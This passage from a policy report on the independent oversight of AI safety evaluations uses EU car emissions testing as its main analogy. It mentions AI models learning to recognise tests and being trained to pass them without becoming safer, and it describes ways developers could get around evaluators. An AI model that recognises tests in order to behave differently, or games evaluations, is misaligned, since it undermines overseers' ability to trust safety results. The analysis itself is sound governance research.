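In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this came to about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for evaluators and approve their methods. Evaluators who worked with only one developer would have to rotate after a set period, and all evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

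The proposal would remove an evaluator's most direct financial reason to please a developer. It would also give the fund some control over test conditions through its list of approved methods. But a developer could still get around a critical evaluator. It could stop contributing after a harsh report, unless the law made contributions compulsory. It could also refuse access to an unreleased model, or agree to a review of only a few claims, much as OpenAI did in its November agreements.

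Control of the fund would also matter. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the developers, provide the initial money. They want both civil society and industry to have a say in running the fund, partly because rivals who pool resources can face problems under competition law. A public levy would be less exposed to the developers' influence, but it would need legislation and would probably take longer to start.

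### European car tests

European governments, rather than manufacturers, decided how to test new cars for carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which are closely tied to fuel consumption. For years, each model followed the same public sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, which made the results repeatable and easy to compare. But *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), by the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), explains that the procedure, last amended in the 1990s, was not designed to measure average fuel use. Manufacturers could exploit some of its features to get artificially low results. For example, they could fully charge a car's battery before the test so that the engine had less to do.

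*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), an update of the same study, compared official results with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars. In 2001 the average car emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory. By 2017 the gap was 39%. Official emissions fell 30% over this period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. With the gap added back, emissions fell only 10%, from about 184 to about 165 grams.

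The gap grew especially quickly from about 2007, around when the EU made its CO2 limits compulsory, and it often jumped when a manufacturer redesigned a model. This suggests that engineers were designing cars for the test. Drivers who volunteer their fuel records may not be typical, but the gap also grew in data from company fleets and magazine tests. The average driver paid about €400 more per year for fuel than the official figures implied.

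From 2017 the EU replaced the old laboratory procedure with a more realistic one, which narrowed the gap:

| Cars | Laboratory test | Extra CO2 on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 8% |
| 2017 | Old | 39% |
| 2018, German drivers' records | New | About 14% |
| 2021, petrol | New | 23.7% |
| 2021, diesel | New | 18.1% |

The 2018 figure comes from ICCT, and the 2021 figures are the European Commission's, as reported in Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Because the sources differ, the table can't show whether the gap grew again after 2018. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the Commission compares their readings with the official results, so regulators can now check whether the gap is growing. National authorities must also test cars already in use.

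The damage from the old procedure still showed in later figures. Official emissions from German petrol, diesel and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, but their emissions on the road fell by only 5.8% (ICCT, 2024).

The pattern was similar for nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at the centre of the 2015 diesel scandal. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls properly only during it. Other manufacturers' diesels also had high emissions. The Swedish research institute IVL found that average emissions on the road barely changed through five generations of EU standards, even though the limits became much stricter.

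In September 2017 the EU added an emissions test on ordinary roads. A car carries portable measuring equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. The rules are public, but traffic, weather and the route vary, so engineers can't tune a car to one exact sequence of speeds. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) credits this test with finally bringing diesel emissions into line with the requirements. In roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow, however, most diesels certified after the change were still above the limit, though they emitted about 60% less on average.

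Outside control of content worked badly here because the content stayed the same for too long and manufacturers had a strong reason to learn it. By contrast, Euro NCAP, an independent crash-test programme, has chosen its own tests since 1997 and revised them repeatedly. Carmakers at first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo did five months later. They take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. A crash test is also harder to exploit, because a car that protects the dummies will usually protect people in a similar crash.

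AI tests are more like the old emissions test. A developer can train a model on tasks like those in a public test without making it safer elsewhere. The model may also learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their software to do so.

### Approving the scope in advance

An outside body could influence what developers test without writing any tests. It could require each developer to submit a list of the risks, systems and claims it intends to test, and reject a list that omits something important. Protection Profiles do this for whole classes of security products, and the FDA can object to a drug company's trial protocol. The outside body needs the power to reject a list because otherwise it can only negotiate, as the assessors did with OpenAI.

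A developer could still list every risk and then test for some of them poorly, so approval has to cover the test conditions too. It could also get a plan approved for one version of a system and later add tools that make it more dangerous. The outside body also can't demand a test for a danger that only the developer has noticed.

The developer would have to disclose unreleased systems, and perhaps research plans, to people outside the company. Reviewing each model separately would also take time. The FDA's 45-day target for assessing a trial design is far longer than the notice AI evaluators often get of a release. The outside body could save time by approving one plan per developer each year, with a short review for each new model, though an unexpected ability might fall outside the annual plan. The body would need staff who know enough to have written the plan themselves. Staff who had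 approved a weak plan may also be slow to criticise it, because they would share the blame.

### Tests the developer has not seen

An outside body could publish the subjects and scoring rules but keep the tasks secret, as a school examination board does. Developers then couldn't train a model to pass those tasks or adjust the harness to suit them. This would combine a common minimum with some of the unpredictability that helped the road test for cars.

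Test tasks may not stay secret, because most outside evaluators access models through the developer's computers, where the developer could record every task. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 tasks, draws 100 at random for each test, and tests four models a year from the same developer. A developer that keeps records would see about 52% of the tasks (1 − 0.9^7) after seven tests, which would take less than two years. The evaluator could forbid the developer to keep records, or run the model on computers that neither side can secretly inspect. Otherwise it must keep writing new tasks, which in biology or hacking requires scarce experts.

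Developers can also train a model on the general type of task used in a test. In moderation this may be harmless, since a model that has learned to refuse many kinds of dangerous requests is safer. But a model may learn the style of a test without learning the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

Secret tasks are also harder to check for mistakes. OpenAI found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified by examining its tasks and hidden tests, which a developer could not do with a secret set. A developer that fails because of a faulty task would have a fair complaint but could not prove it. The outside body could let a second evaluator inspect the tasks, and publish tasks after retiring them.

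### Developers' own tests in outside hands

Developers have useful tests that they don't publish. They could give these to an outside body, which would keep them private, run them on several companies' models under the same conditions, and publish the results. Developers would no longer administer the tests, but their expertise would still be used.

A developer could have trained its model on the test it wrote, and it could submit only tests on which its model does well. One remedy is to disregard each model's score on its own developer's test. If five developers each contributed a test, every model would be scored on four tests written by competitors. No developer could choose the tests that counted for its own model, though one might contribute a test designed to make a rival's model do badly. A risk that all five preferred to ignore would also go untested, so an outside body would need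 the power to add its own tests.

The need for secrecy is a serious problem. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and it reveals what its author considers dangerous. Competitors might learn about an unreleased product from a test written for it. The outside body would therefore need strong security and staff trusted by all the companies. It would also have to confirm that the developer released the same model it tested, which is difficult if the developer keeps changing the model up to the day of release.

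### Refusing a certificate

Refusing a certificate has legal effect if a developer needs the certificate to do something, such as release a model or sell it to the government. The developer then has a reason to cooperate with an evaluator even when it dislikes the findings. The power to refuse doesn't depend on who wrote the test, so it can enforce a narrow standard as easily as a broad one.

A developer could avoid the certificate by keeping a dangerous model for internal use if the law covered only public releases. It could also release the model first in another country, or describe a substantially new model as an update to a certified one. The law would have to define which systems need a certificate and which changes require a new one, and those definitions would go out of date as quickly as the tests.

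Mistakes would also matter more. A wrong refusal could keep a useful model from customers for months, while a wrong approval would give official backing to a dangerous one. Officials who know this may hesitate to refuse, particularly if the evidence is uncertain and the developer is large.

A smaller penalty may therefore deter more if officials are more likely to impose it. If they would impose a $100 million penalty in only 1% of cases, its expected cost to a developer is $1 million. For a $5 million penalty imposed half the time, the expected cost is $2.5 million. An outside body could also have a fallback for a developer with inadequate evidence, such as requiring stricter safeguards and closer monitoring. The output floor is similar in that it limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model without stopping the bank from lending.

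Gujarat's regulator could impose penalties ranging from warning letters to cutting off a factory's electricity. Its records for the factories in the study link 8,627 inspections between 2008 and 2011 to 4,269 warnings, penalties and other actions. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year. Factories received more citations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a serious penalty.
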